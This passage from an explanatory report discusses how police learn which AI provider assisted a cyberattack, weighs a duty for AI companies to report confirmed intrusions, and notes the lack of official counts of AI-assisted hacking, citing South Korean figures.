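All these procedures depend on police knowing which company to ask. Police may be able to tell from a victim's server where an attack came from, but seldom which AI model helped to plan it. They usually learn that from a seized device or a confession, and by then the company may have deleted the chats. In the Kaikatsu Club case, ten months passed between the discovery of the first suspect and his arrest for the attack. The best argument for requiring providers to tip off police is that it avoids this problem.

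A duty to report every suspicious user would probably do more harm than good. Security professionals legitimately ask about the same subjects as criminals, and the American child-abuse tipline shows the problems caused by sending police large numbers of reports with little information. The duty would also give companies a reason to read more of their customers' private conversations. Requiring companies to notify police only when they have confirmed that a user broke into an identifiable organisation would avoid most of these problems. In Anthropic's case, that would have meant one report naming at least 17 victims, and police could have warned any who did not yet know.

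### No official count

No police force or prosecution service appears to publish figures on AI-assisted intrusions. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI consists mainly of fraud, and the Japanese figures on unauthorised access do not separate cases that involved AI. The nearest official number comes from South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, which said in mid-October 2026 that attacks by suspected AI agents had affected 16 financial firms since the start of the month and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). It is uncertain how many of these attacks involved AI, because a fast automated attack can look much the same to a bank whether or not an AI model directed it.

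Companies' reports can't fill the gap, because each covers only the misuse that one company detected and chose to publish. Police have better evidence once they solve a case. Seoul police could say that AI had helped with 60 of about 90 intrusions because they had the suspects and records of the hacking. A force that recorded, for every hacking case it solved, whether AI had helped would soon have a useful, if incomplete, series of data.
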